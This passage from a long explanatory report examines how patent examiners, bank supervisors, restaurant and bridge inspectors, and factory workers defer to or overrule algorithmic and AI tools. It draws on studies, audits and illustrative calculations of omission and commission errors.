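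Freedom to overrule an algorithm does not always improve decisions, either. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) checked property tax valuations in Dakar, Senegal, against real estate assessors' values. The algorithms were more accurate and fairer than the officials, and fully rule-based valuation also did better than hybrid methods that combined rules with officials' discretion. Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with property owners. Officials can improve on an algorithm by overriding it only if they know something relevant that it leaves out, as Senegal's audit inspectors apparently did and its property valuers did not.

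## Patent examiners and AI prior-art search

A patent examiner can't see what prior art a search tool has left out, whereas a tax inspector can at least see a risk score and dispute it.

A patent application contains a description, usually some drawings, and a set of claims, numbered sentences that define what nobody else may make or sell without permission. The examiner works out what the claims cover, searches for prior art and compares it with the claims. A claim is not new if a single earlier document discloses everything in it, and it is obvious if a skilled person would have had good reason to combine several documents and arrive at it. The examiner then sends an office action, a letter that sets out any objections, to the applicant, who can argue against them or narrow the claims.

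*AI Prior Art Search* (2025) calls search the "most labor-intensive task" in examination. Search mistakes are also the hardest to see. An examiner who rejects a claim over prior art has to name the documents, and the applicant's attorney will read them closely. When an examiner allows a claim after finding nothing that rules it out, the file looks much the same whether there was nothing to find or the examiner missed something, and the applicant who gets the patent won't complain. Overreliance on a search tool therefore mostly produces omission errors.

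### How similarity search works

Examiners have traditionally searched with keywords, which fail when a relevant document uses different words for the same thing. *Query Expansion for Patent Searching using Word Embedding and Professional Crowdsourcing* (2019) gives the example of a claim to a "salt". An examiner can't allow the claim if an earlier document discloses sodium chloride, which is one kind of salt, but a search for "salt" may not find that document. Examiners learn with experience which variants to try.

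A similarity search starts from a whole text instead of chosen keywords. Software turns the application and every document in the database into vectors, or lists of numbers, and ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the application's. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Cosine similarity between vectors without negative numbers ranges from 0, for texts with nothing in common, to 1, for vectors that point in the same direction.

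Suppose an application claims a heated bath of salt and water. Document A describes heating sodium chloride in water, and document B describes salt in water without heating. The simplest vectors count how often each term occurs. An embedding is a vector that software learns from large amounts of text, so that terms used in similar contexts get similar numbers. If an embedding treats "salt" and "sodium chloride" as the same, the similarities are:

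| | Counting words | Treating the two terms as the same |
|---|---|---|
| Document A (the relevant one) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Document B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Ranking by word counts puts the wrong document first, and ranking by embeddings corrects the order. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and place related terms near each other without making them identical.

Text similarity still differs from the legal test for prior art, because the cosine between two texts is the same in both directions and the legal test usually isn't symmetrical. For example, an earlier document on sodium chloride defeats a claim to any salt, but one on salts in general usually doesn't defeat a claim to sodium chloride.

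The tool may also compare the wrong parts of the text. An examiner has to read a claim as broadly as is reasonable. Suppose an application describes a hair clip but claims any clip with two spring arms. A similarity search on the full text will tend to return hair clips, even though a clip for closing bags of crisps might already have every feature in the claim.

Researchers often test AI search tools against the documents that examiners cited in their search reports. *Automating the search for a patent's prior art* (2019) used this test and then a second one, based on documents that a patent attorney considered relevant. The second test is useful because, in the first, a better document that the examiner missed counts as a mistake by the tool.

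The problem gets worse once examiners use the tools. If examiners cite the documents a tool ranks highly, later search reports will match its rankings more closely, and the tool will score better against those reports without having improved. The Dutch tax authority had a similar problem when it tested risk models on data from its own monitoring list.

### Classification

Patent offices also give each application codes that group inventions by technology. The US office uses the Cooperative Patent Classification. A search can use the codes as a filter that excludes documents in other classes, or as one input among several. Offices also use the codes to send applications to examiners who know the field.

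*Recent Developments in AI and USPTO Open Data* (2022) reports that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had deployed an AI system to mark which classification codes relate to an application's claims. The office had trained the system on its own annotated patents and was extending it to assign the full set of codes.

A wrong code can both steer the search away from the relevant documents and send the application to an examiner who doesn't know the field well enough to notice that they are missing. If the hair clip's codes cover only hairdressing, an examiner of hairdressing products will receive a list of hairdressing products, and nothing on it will look out of place.

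### Tools at the US patent office

The US patent office has introduced AI search in stages, as described in *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners*, an article on the patent news site IPWatchdog, and *AI Use at the USPTO*, an overview by the law firm OBWB.

| Tool | Introduced | Starting point | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Like This | March 2020, for some examiners | A document the examiner picks | Similar patent documents |
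| Similarity Search | September 2022, reaching most examiners by late that year | The application's text | A ranked list of possible prior art |
| DesignVision | July 2025, for design patents | Up to seven images | Similar-looking designs and trademarks |
| SCOUT | By June 2025 | The application's text | A summary from a language model |

Similarity Search doesn't use an application's drawings, which OBWB considers a particular weakness for machines and chemicals. A drawing can quickly show how two parts fit together, while the text may describe the arrangement vaguely. DesignVision compares images, but it covers design patents, which protect how a product looks, not how it works.

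Patent examiners ran one AI search tool almost 850,000 times between March 2024 and February 2025, according to an official quoted in Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025). The official expected close to a million uses in that fiscal year. The figure counts searches, so it doesn't show whether examiners relied on the results. An examiner who glances at the list and then spends three hours on keyword searches is counted the same way as one who reads the list and stops searching.

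The office expects its AI tools to add to examiners' usual searches, not to replace them entirely. For DesignVision, it planned to record in each application's file how many images the examiner uploaded, which filters they applied and what the search returned. Such records could at least show whether examiners keep searching after seeing the tool's results.

In September 2026 the USPTO had more than 20 AI capabilities and wanted more for drafting and searching (Will, 2026, *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*). A month later its acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review of an application to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). The office has reason to speed up reviews. The GAO found that although the backlog of unexamined applications had fallen from about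 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, it was still far above the goal of under 599,000, and the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11%.

AI summaries could make examiners' own keyword searches less useful as a check on the similarity search. SCOUT uses language models to summarise applications and help examiners understand the technology. If a summary leaves out an important feature of the invention, an examiner who relies on it will choose keywords that leave out the feature too. The keyword search may then miss the same documents as the similarity search.

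### The automated search pilot

In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot that gave applicants the results of an AI prior-art search before an examiner had looked at their applications. According to *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* (Pfeiper, Pollack and Werber, 2026), the tool used an application's classification, description, claims and abstract to search US patents, published US applications and foreign patent documents. The applicant then received a notice listing up to 10 documents, most relevant first. Applicants did not have to respond, but they could narrow their claims, ask for a delay, or abandon the application and recover some of their fees.

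Pfeiper and colleagues, who are attorneys, advised applicants not to treat the tool's list as a preview of the examiner's search. The tool looked for documents similar to the application as a whole, but an examiner searches for anything that falls within the broadest reasonable reading of the claims.

Few applicants joined the pilot. By 16 April 2026 the office had received 169 petitions and granted 76, fewer than 5% of the roughly 1,600 applications it had first planned to accept. It had already waived the fee and doubled its target to 3,200. It then extended the deadline to 1 June, saying it needed more information to evaluate the programme (USPTO, 2026). The pilot has since closed to new petitions, according to USPTO's *Automated search pilot program*.

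OBWB suggests that the office closed the pilot for lack of interest, citing the 76 petitions granted out of 169. The small number of petitions suggests weak interest, but the share granted doesn't, because it depended on the office and its eligibility rules. The pilot also always had an end date, so its closure may need no special explanation.

The office designed the pilot to learn how early results affect applicants' decisions, not whether examiners defer to the tool. In the Federal Register (2025) notice that set up the pilot, the office promised to publish the numbers of petitions received and granted, but these don't measure the quality of the searches.

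The pilot did leave some useful records. When one of these applications is published, its file includes the notice, so anyone can compare the tool's documents with the ones the examiner later relied on. If examiners often rejected claims using documents that were not on the tool's list, they must have searched beyond it. Few such rejections might mean that examiners deferred to the list, or that the list was good. The file may not settle which, because examiners have to record a document from the notice on their official list of references only if they use it in a rejection, so a reader can't be sure whether they studied the other documents or ignored them.

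### An application worded to hide prior art

A similarity search starts from text the applicant wrote, and some applicants would prefer that it find no prior art. An application for a bicycle bell could call it a "manually actuated acoustic alert element" and never use the word "bell".

Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, tested the effect of patent application wording that hides relevant prior art. Participants in their experiment searched for prior art against such an application using either a machine-learning tool or keywords, with or without expert guidance. The researchers also analysed observational data on patent examination.

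Choudhury and colleagues found that machine learning was biased towards prior art whose text resembled the claims, and that people needed knowledge of the field to find the most relevant documents. They attribute the bias to "input incompleteness", meaning that the tool's input lacks necessary information, sometimes because an applicant has left it out on purpose. An expert can supply what is missing. For example, someone who knows bicycles will recognise an "acoustic alert element" as a bell and search for bells.

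This is good evidence that a search tool can miss relevant documents for a predictable reason and that expertise helps compensate. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because a participant who used the tool and missed the hidden document may have accepted its results too readily or may not have known what else to look for. Only the first is overreliance, but expert guidance would help in both cases.

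The experiment is also older than Similarity Search and today's language models. A modern embedding might well place "acoustic alert element" close to "bell", and a language model can restate a claim in plain words before anyone searches. In late 2025 *AI Prior Art Search* judged that a newer search model, SEARCHFORMER, was moderately better than classical methods but still could not get from similar text to the technical essence of an invention as a human expert can. That judgement covers only one model, and newer ones may do better. Better embeddings wouldn't help much when the important feature appears only in a drawing, because Similarity Search doesn't use drawings.

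If Choudhury and colleagues are right about expertise, recent changes at the US patent office are a concern. The GAO found that the office had cut examiners' training and that the share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. Losing experienced examiners would matter most, but the overall rate doesn't show how many of them left.

### Complaints about the tools

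Some people who have seen the tools' results have criticized them. In a comment on IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026), an anonymous reader who claimed to be a patent attorney in the pilot wrote that three of the 10 documents a client had received were "at best tangentially relevant", and that the other seven were so different in structure that they would not have supported a rejection. Another anonymous commenter wrote that examiners had repeatedly told managers that the AI search was ineffective.

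The attorney's comment is the more useful of the two because it is first-hand and specific. The client had hoped to learn about close prior art and amend the claims early, so the attorney had no obvious reason to criticize the tool unfairly. The application was also in a mechanical field, where a text-based search should be weakest. But the comment covers only one application, and the list would also have looked poor if the invention was new, because a similarity search returns the nearest documents even when none of them is close. Only a thorough independent search could show whether the tool had missed anything.

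The comment about examiners is second-hand and gives no numbers. At most, it is a hint that some examiners distrust the tool, which would not fit the idea that examiners simply defer to it. The examiners and others who spoke to the GAO are a much better source, but the concerns about examination quality in the GAO's report are about heavier workloads and reduced training, not bad search results.

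OBWB, by contrast, worries that examiners rely too much on Similarity Search. It sees a surge in examiners combining five or more documents to argue that an invention is obvious, and suggests that they may be mixing pieces from the tool's ranked list. The firm admits that this is anecdotal, and it is not neutral, since it advises applicants to challenge such rejections. A better search could produce the same pattern by finding more relevant documents.

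Attorneys are unlikely to notice the more likely mistake, a missed document, because they have little reason to look for one that would have kept a client from getting the patent. They will notice commission errors, such as a rejection based on a document that doesn't show what the examiner thinks it shows, because they see the documents an examiner used against their clients.

### How to measure deference in a search

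An experiment could measure omission errors directly by using applications for which researchers already know the decisive document, such as those behind patents that a court or patent office later cancelled because of prior art the original examiner had missed. Researchers would give each application to three groups of examiners. The first would search with keywords only. The second would also get the AI tool's list, with the decisive document near the top. The third would get the same list without that document, but could still find it by searching the database by hand.

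To test whether examiners defer to a search tool, removing a relevant document from its results is better than waiting for the tool to miss one. The documents a tool misses often have unusual wording, so examiners would struggle to find them by keyword too, and researchers could easily mistake that difficulty for deference.

Suppose the results were as follows:

| Group | Share who find the decisive document |
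|---|---|
| Keywords only | 60% |
| Tool's list includes it | 90% |
| Tool's list omits it | 35% |

The list helps by 30 percentage points when it includes the document and does 25 points of harm when it doesn't. If the tool omits the decisive document in a fraction *m* of applications, the share of examiners who find it is

$$0.90(1 - m) + 0.35\,m$$

If the tool omits the document in 20% of applications (*m* = 0.2), 79% of examiners find it, compared with 60% using keywords alone. In this example, the office would do better without the tool only if the tool omitted the document in more than about 55% of applications.

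The 25-point gap could have more than one cause. Reading 10 documents takes time, so examiners with a list may search less by hand even if they don't trust it. Researchers could test this by logging how much examiners search after reading the list, and by giving another group more time to see whether the gap closes. They could also show another group the same incomplete list with a colleague's name on it. If that group missed the document just as often, the problem would be having a list at all, rather than a machine having made it, much as most of the Greek teachers' error came from the mark already on the page.

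Examiners would behave differently if they knew that somebody had tampered with the list, so most of the applications should come with an unaltered list. The researchers would also have to hide the patents' later history, because an examiner could otherwise look up the answer in the court case.

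## Bank supervisors and automated risk flags

Bank examiners return to every bank, so they can find problems that software missed, whereas a document missed in a patent search may never be found. US regulators must examine each insured bank on site at least once a year, or every 18 months if it is fairly small and well run. When examiners find a bank in poor shape, they can see from the records whether the software had raised a concern about it.

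Examiners visit a bank to read loan files, question managers and judge whether it could survive heavy losses or a rush of withdrawals. In the United States, they rate the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements from 1 (least concern) to 5, then give it an overall rating. A poor rating can restrict the bank's dividends and mergers. Between visits, examiners rely mainly on the figures the bank reports, and much supervisory technology is used to monitor those figures.

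### Scores, anomalies and documents

An early-warning score estimates how likely a bank is to get into trouble. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, has used a statistical model called SCOR to predict banks' ratings from their quarterly reports. According to the FDIC inspector general's evaluation *Offsite Reviews of 1- and 2-Rated Institutions* (2019), SCOR listed banks rated 1 or 2 that had at least a 50% chance of falling to 3 or worse within a year. Officials could change that threshold to make the list longer or shorter. Another model scored banks' risk based on rapid growth and unstable funding and listed those at or above the 98th percentile, so it flagged some banks every quarter, however healthy the industry was.

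Simpler flags mark anomalies in the reported data. The FDIC also reviewed any bank whose assets grew more than 15% in one quarter.

Newer tools analyse text. *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025) describes several used by the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises more than 110 banking groups. Athena searches millions of pages and summarises them, showing its sources. Delphi combines market indicators with social media to detect emerging risks. Heimdall translates the questionnaires that banks submit when the ECB assesses whether their managers are fit for the job, and highlights relevant passages. The ECB wants tools that work for one team to be adopted across European supervision, but this would also spread the tools' faults.

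Few financial authorities make sustained use of language models. In advanced economies, 85% use supervisory technology of some kind, according to Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026). But in a 2025 survey of 148 supervisors, which Fernández, Charnay and colleagues reported in a 2026 article for S&P Global, only 2% had generative AI in sustained use. Another 16% had deployed it to a limited extent, 16% were running pilots, 30% were exploring it and 36% said it did not yet apply to their work. A survey of 130 regulators on AI more broadly, published in April 2026, also found 2% at the most advanced stage, according to National Technology's *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. The best evidence on how examiners treat automated flags therefore comes from statistical models.

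### An invented example with 1,000 banks

Suppose 20 of 1,000 banks are in trouble. A model flags 80% of the troubled banks and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | In trouble | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The flags are useful because a flagged bank has about a 25% chance of being in trouble, compared with 2% for a bank picked at random. But three flags in four are false, so about a quarter of examiners who follow up five flags will find nothing wrong at any of the five banks. Those examiners may stop taking later flags seriously.

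Examiners learn a different habit from clean results. Only one unflagged bank in 234 is in trouble. If the model produces a new list each year, an examiner responsible for ten unflagged banks will come across a troubled one about once in 23 years, so looking hard at unflagged banks will seem like a waste of time.

An examiner can learn from the same model both to dismiss its flags and to assume that nothing is wrong when it raises none. The first habit looks like algorithm aversion and the second leads to omission errors, but neither requires a general opinion about machines.

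The lesson about flags can also go out of date. If *b* is the share of banks in trouble, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.05\,(1-b)}$$

In a calm year with 10 troubled banks, about 14% of flags are right. In a crisis with 200 troubled banks, 80% of the same model's flags are right. Examiners who learned to dismiss flags in calm years would then dismiss mostly correct ones.

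### Repeat flags at the FDIC

The FDIC OIG examined how the agency responded to real flags between the end of 2014 and the end of 2017, a calm period for US banks. Case managers, who each follow a group of banks from a regional office, did 1,665 reviews of banks the models had listed. Only 47 of these reviews, or 3%, changed the agency's plans for supervising the bank, for example by bringing forward an examination.

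This figure does not measure how often case managers wrongly dismissed flags, because they may have looked carefully and found that most flags were false or that the next scheduled examination was soon enough. To find the wrong dismissals, someone would have to check what case managers had concluded about each flagged bank that later got into trouble.

Most of the reviews covered banks that the models listed repeatedly. The models listed 128 banks in at least 7 of the 13 quarters, and these banks accounted for 1,204 reviews. Case managers recommended going on site after 7 of those reviews. If those 7 recommendations are comparable with the 47 changes of plan, the other 461 reviews led to 40 changes, or about 9%. A bank's early flags therefore seem to have been much more informative than its later ones.

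Of the 32 case managers whom the inspector general interviewed, 22 said the programme would work better without repeat flags that raised no new concern. Eight said they spent no more than an hour on a bank they had recently reviewed, while seven said they spent over four hours. Some of the shorter reviews probably reflect what the case managers already knew about a bank, but one would also expect short reviews based on the invented example.

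Senior officials replied that a bank's figures rarely stay the same from one quarter to the next, and that a bank growing fast on unstable funding deserves attention every time. The inspector general sided with them and recommended training. The officials have a point about slow-building risks, but training doesn't make a repeat flag more informative. Showing case managers what had changed since their last review might do more to keep them reading.

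A flag can also narrow what a reviewer looks at. Twenty of the 32 case managers checked only the problem that had triggered the flag, and the other 12 assessed the whole bank. A case manager who checks only a bank's fast growth may miss careless lending.

Banks that the models did not list were a larger problem. During the period, 244 banks fell from a rating of 1 or 2 to a 3 or 4. The models had listed 67 of them, or 27%, far below the 80% in the invented example. Other lists and the regional offices added 27 more, which left 150 that the programme had not identified. Weak management contributed to 72 of those downgrades and weak control of lending to 53, and neither is an item in a quarterly report. About a quarter of the 150 banks had also filed corrections to their reports, so the models had used wrong figures.

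Examiners did not make omission errors at these 150 banks, since they downgraded them. They generally found the problems on site, at examinations that the law requires whether or not a model flags the bank. This requirement limits how long examiners can stay away from a bank that the models miss, though 18 months is a long time for a bank in trouble. Nobody knows how many other weak banks both the models and the examiners missed.

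### Overruling a score at the Federal Reserve

*The Bank Exams Tailored to Risk Process Promotes Risk-Focused Supervision* (2025), a review by the Federal Reserve Board's Office of Inspector General, measured how often examiners overrule a model's risk classification. The Federal Reserve introduced the models, known as BETR, in 2019 for examining banks with less than $10 billion in assets. They classify a bank's risk as low, moderate or high in each of ten areas, such as credit and liquidity. Examiners should change any classification they think is wrong and must record their reasons.

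At three regional Reserve Banks in 2022 and 2023, examiners raised the credit class in 24% of examinations and lowered it in 4%, leaving it unchanged in about 72%. They often raised it because a bank had lent heavily to farms or commercial property. They raised the liquidity class in 14% of examinations, frequently citing rising interest rates.

These examiners did not accept every score. But as in the Dutch case, an override rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they deferred too much, and the inspector general did not assess how accurate the models were. Examiners may also have raised classes without distrusting models in general, since BETR leaves out qualitative facts that they may know, such as an unusual business model.

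The imbalance between raising and lowering classes fits the institutional view. Of 16 staff interviewed, only 2 felt pressure to keep the model's class, and both said that pressure was more likely when they wanted to lower it. One described an informal policy against lowering classes at their Reserve Bank. Examiners are easy to blame if they lower a bank's class and it then fails, whereas raising a class needlessly only wastes some hours. But the banks may also have been riskier than the models suggested, and in 2022 the Federal Reserve told examiners to use at least a moderate class for certain lenders with a lot of commercial property loans.

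BETR also assigns fewer suggested hours and a shorter set of checks to a low-risk class, so an examiner can look less closely just by following the procedure, without being complacent. In the 18 examinations that the inspector general reviewed in detail, a low-risk class did not appear to make examiners less willing to criticise or downgrade a bank. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and examiners can't criticise problems they missed because the checks were shorter. One staff member's sensible precaution was to vary the areas examined in depth so that even low-risk ones got a thorough look every few examinations.

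Some staff wanted to know more about what went into the scores, but none of them mentioned the summary document that lists each model's measures and automatic increases. An examiner who doesn't know that a model has already raised a bank's class because of a risk could raise it again for the same risk.

In the euro area, supervisors adjust a much simpler figure, the ECB's automatic score for a bank. It is the average of four scores, for the bank's business model, governance, capital and liquidity, each from 1 (low risk) to 4. A bank with scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4 averages 2, even if the 4 is for a shortage of cash that could close it within days. Supervisors can therefore improve the result by one notch or worsen it by two. Bobeică and Oprică, in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, found that between 2017 and 2024 such adjustments accounted for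 41% of the movement in banks' overall scores when the scores improved and 47% when they worsened. Supervisors thus still exercised judgement when given a computed starting point, although an average is not AI and they also use judgement in setting the four scores.

### When overruling helps

Like Senegal's audit inspectors, bank examiners may know things that a model leaves out. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts the Federal Reserve's ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies from past ratings, accounts and market data. It explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings between 2005 and 2023. Examiners never saw its predictions, so they could not have been deferring to it when they agreed with it. The gap between their ratings and the model's was 0.027 of a grade larger when they worked on site (12% of the average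 gap) and 0.033 smaller when their office was at least 50 miles from the bank (15%). This suggests that examiners learn things on site that lead them to contradict a computed rating, so a supervisor that replaced visits with automated flags might also weaken its examiners' ability to catch the flags' errors.

Departures can also reflect an examiner's temperament. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Noise*, found that different examiners would rate the same bank differently, partly because they disagreed about how much each issue should count. Examiners' discretionary ratings predicted a bank's later deterioration better than a simple model using only hard data, but machine-learning models beat the ratings on narrow forecasts. Moderate limits on how examiners weigh subjective issues would make the ratings more accurate. Mistakes in either direction are harmful. Beyhaghi and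 colleagues estimate that a rating one grade harsher than predicted shrinks a bank's assets by 5.9%.

### What supervisors ask of banks and publish about themselves

Supervisors expect banks to test their own models thoroughly. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance describes "effective challenge", which is criticism of a model by experts with enough independence and standing to get it changed. It also describes validating models (normally before first use), comparing their outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring them as conditions change. The same principles apply to models that banks buy.

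The guidance is not enforceable and is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that generative and agentic AI may need a different approach. Bowman expects banks to manage these technologies through their other risk controls. The agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve and the OCC raise AI in every routine examination, according to a Reuters story cited in Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). Examiners ask how humans review a system's output and whether anyone can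 shut the system down.

Supervisors publish much less about how well their own tools work. The guidance would cover statistical models like SCOR and BETR if a bank used them. Machado said that every AI use case at the ECB, including prototypes, needs an internal risk assessment, and that supervisors should sample raw data and question anything that looks too neat. Machado also warned that people could routinely accept AI output and lose the ability to challenge it. These controls are sensible, but the speech gives no figures for how often Athena's summaries omit something important or how often supervisors reject a flag. Many authorities might struggle to produce such figures, since 54% of supervisors in the survey reported by Fernández and colleagues said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools.

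Supervisors have a legitimate reason to keep the exact formula secret, because a bank that knew it could arrange its accounts to stay just below the threshold. But a supervisor could keep the formula secret and still publish how many banks it flagged, how many of those got into trouble, and how many unflagged banks did.

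## Safety inspectors and AI-assisted inspection

Bank examiners eventually visit every bank, but many safety inspectors can't reach all the sites they are responsible for. Some use targeting tools, which select sites to inspect. Others use detection tools, which mark possible defects, such as cracks.

The two kinds of tool give inspectors different chances to catch a mistake. If a targeting tool wrongly ranks a clean restaurant as risky, the inspector finds out on arrival, but if it ranks a filthy one as safe, the inspector may not go there for a year. When a detection tool misses a crack, the inspector can still find it by looking.

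### Restaurant inspections in Boston

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) examines a trial of two targeting tools in Boston in February and March 2016. The city's 20 to 30 working inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them.

At the start of each two-week period, the inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The city mixed their top choices with those of two algorithms, neither of them a language model, and gave each inspector the combined list in random order. The simple algorithm used a restaurant's average number of past violations. The complex one was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Engineers had trained it on past violations and data from the review site Yelp.

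The city asked inspectors to work down the list, but they were free to depart from it and often did. The table covers restaurants that only one method ranked in its top 20. Minor violations count for 1 point, and the most serious, such as insufficient refrigeration, count for 5.

| Who picked the restaurant | Restaurants | Share visited | Average violation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
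| Complex algorithm | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Simple algorithm | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |

Inspectors visited their own picks about twice as often as the algorithms' picks, although they found about 5 more points' worth of violations per visit at the algorithms' picks. In 228 visits to these restaurants, they found violations worth about 1,830 points in total. With the same number of visits, they would have found about 10% more if they had visited the same share of each group, and about 40% more if they had visited all the algorithms' picks first.

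These estimates assume that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited, but nobody knows whether they were. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had not gone mainly to the restaurants at the top of the algorithms' lists. Inspectors might still have used local knowledge to pick out the dirtier restaurants, in which case the estimates are too high.

The inspectors most often cited distance as the reason for their choices, but one of the algorithms' picks was often closer than the restaurant they visited next. They also weren't significantly better at choosing restaurants that were overdue for inspection, had serious violations or were popular. In the published version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) conclude that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to pursue other goals, but without improving outcomes overall.

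Algorithm aversion probably wasn't the main reason, because the city told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations but didn't explicitly mention an algorithm. Some evidence suggests that inspectors stuck to their own beliefs about which restaurants were dirty. For example, they thought older businesses were worse, and the restaurants they picked had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' picks.

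Letting inspectors depart from a ranking seems to have made results worse in Boston but better in Senegal, where tax inspectors found more evasion in the cases they chose themselves than in those an algorithm chose.

Boston's inspectors might still have had good reasons to ignore some recommendations. Past violations partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was, so an algorithm that relies on them can send inspectors back to restaurants that just happened to get a strict one. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) reported in an earlier version of the study, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, that the algorithms were also more likely than inspectors to prioritise restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. An inspector who skipped some of those restaurants out of fairness would look the same in the visit records as one who ignored good advice.

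Boston explored targeting for a few more years and then went back to its old system. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable discretion. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them, according to the 2022 version.

### Cracks on simulated bridges

Bridge inspectors often disagree even without AI. *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (Jimenez Gil, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 68% of condition ratings for bridge components were within one point of the average. A tool that marks cracks could make inspections more consistent but could also lead many inspectors to miss the same crack.

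In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) had people inspect a simulated bridge by drone, either unaided or with an AI aid that was 80% accurate. They found that vigilance, the intensity of mental processing and the way people scanned the bridge could all affect performance. For each condition, they also identified gaze patterns associated with a higher chance of missing damage. In a related dissertation, *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance* (2024), Dalilian used brain activity, eye movements and drone-controller inputs to predict when an inspector would miss a crack. Such signals could help warn inspectors whose attention is slipping, but they don't show whether the AI aid caused the lapse.

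Two aids with an accuracy of 80% could also make very different errors. If 20 of a bridge's 100 sections are cracked, an aid that never marks anything classifies 80 sections correctly but misses every crack. Another aid with the same accuracy could find every crack and wrongly mark 20 sound sections. An experiment with the first aid would test for omission errors, and one with the second would test for commission errors.

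The simulation also differed from a real inspection. Jimenez Gil and colleagues point out that its only defects were cracks in random places, so experienced inspectors might have gained nothing from knowing where bridges usually fail. Participants with more drone-flying experience were more accurate, which suggests the task partly tested how well they could steer. *Risks Related to Advanced Bridge Monitoring Technologies* (2026) reports that newer crack detectors reach up to 92% accuracy on real drone images. An inspector using one might see fewer errors and become less wary.

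An earlier experiment did include both false alarms and misses. In *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems*, Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard (2020) had 28 people look for targets around a virtual bridge while software drew boxes or outlines around possible ones. The software was right in about 60% of cases, with 20% false alarms and 20% misses. Van Dam and colleagues don't describe the participants as bridge inspectors.

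People found significantly more targets with either of two styles of box than with no marks. On average, people also missed fewer targets with the marks, but this difference was not significant. The reported results combine targets the software marked with those it left unmarked, so they would not show whether the marks helped people find the marked targets but distracted them from the unmarked ones.

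Some designers want inspectors to search less. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* describes a crack detector as a "safety-oriented filter" that shifts inspectors' attention from searching exhaustively to checking what it has marked. In testing, the detector rarely missed long, continuous cracks, and most of its false alarms were short segments that an inspector could check. But an inspector who checks only the marks won't find any cracks the detector missed.

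Suppose an inspector working alone finds 80% of cracks and a detector finds 95%. If their misses are independent and the inspector still searches the whole bridge, together they find 99%. If the inspector checks only the places the detector marks, they find at most 95%. That is much better than the inspector alone, but it misses five times as many cracks as a full search with the detector.

In 2026, California's transport department, Caltrans, described a project that would display detected damage as holograms on the structure. Inspectors would see the marks and the real surface together, which should make false alarms easier to reject but might also make unmarked concrete look safe.

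### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The best measurements of how often people catch a detection tool's errors come from factory staff, not safety inspectors. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran an experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland in the summer of 2021. The final sample was 48 workers who knew the products and had experience of quality control. Each judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective.

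An image-recognition system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could be wrong. Some workers saw only the score, so the system was a "black box" to them. The others also saw a heatmap that coloured the parts of the image the system had flagged as possible defects.

Workers with only the score overruled 86.4% of the system's wrong predictions, and those with heatmaps overruled 96.9%. Both figures are far higher than in most of the experiments described so far. But the system's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards, missing 2 defective ones and wrongly flagging 3 sound ones, so the groups differed by about half an error per worker.

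The groups differed much more in how often they rejected correct predictions. Workers with only the score followed 93.5% of those, compared with 98.6% for workers with heatmaps. Converting the percentages into boards gives the following averages:

| Mistakes per worker | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct prediction (of about 195) | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Accepted a wrong prediction (of about 5) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
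| Total | 13.4 | 2.9 |

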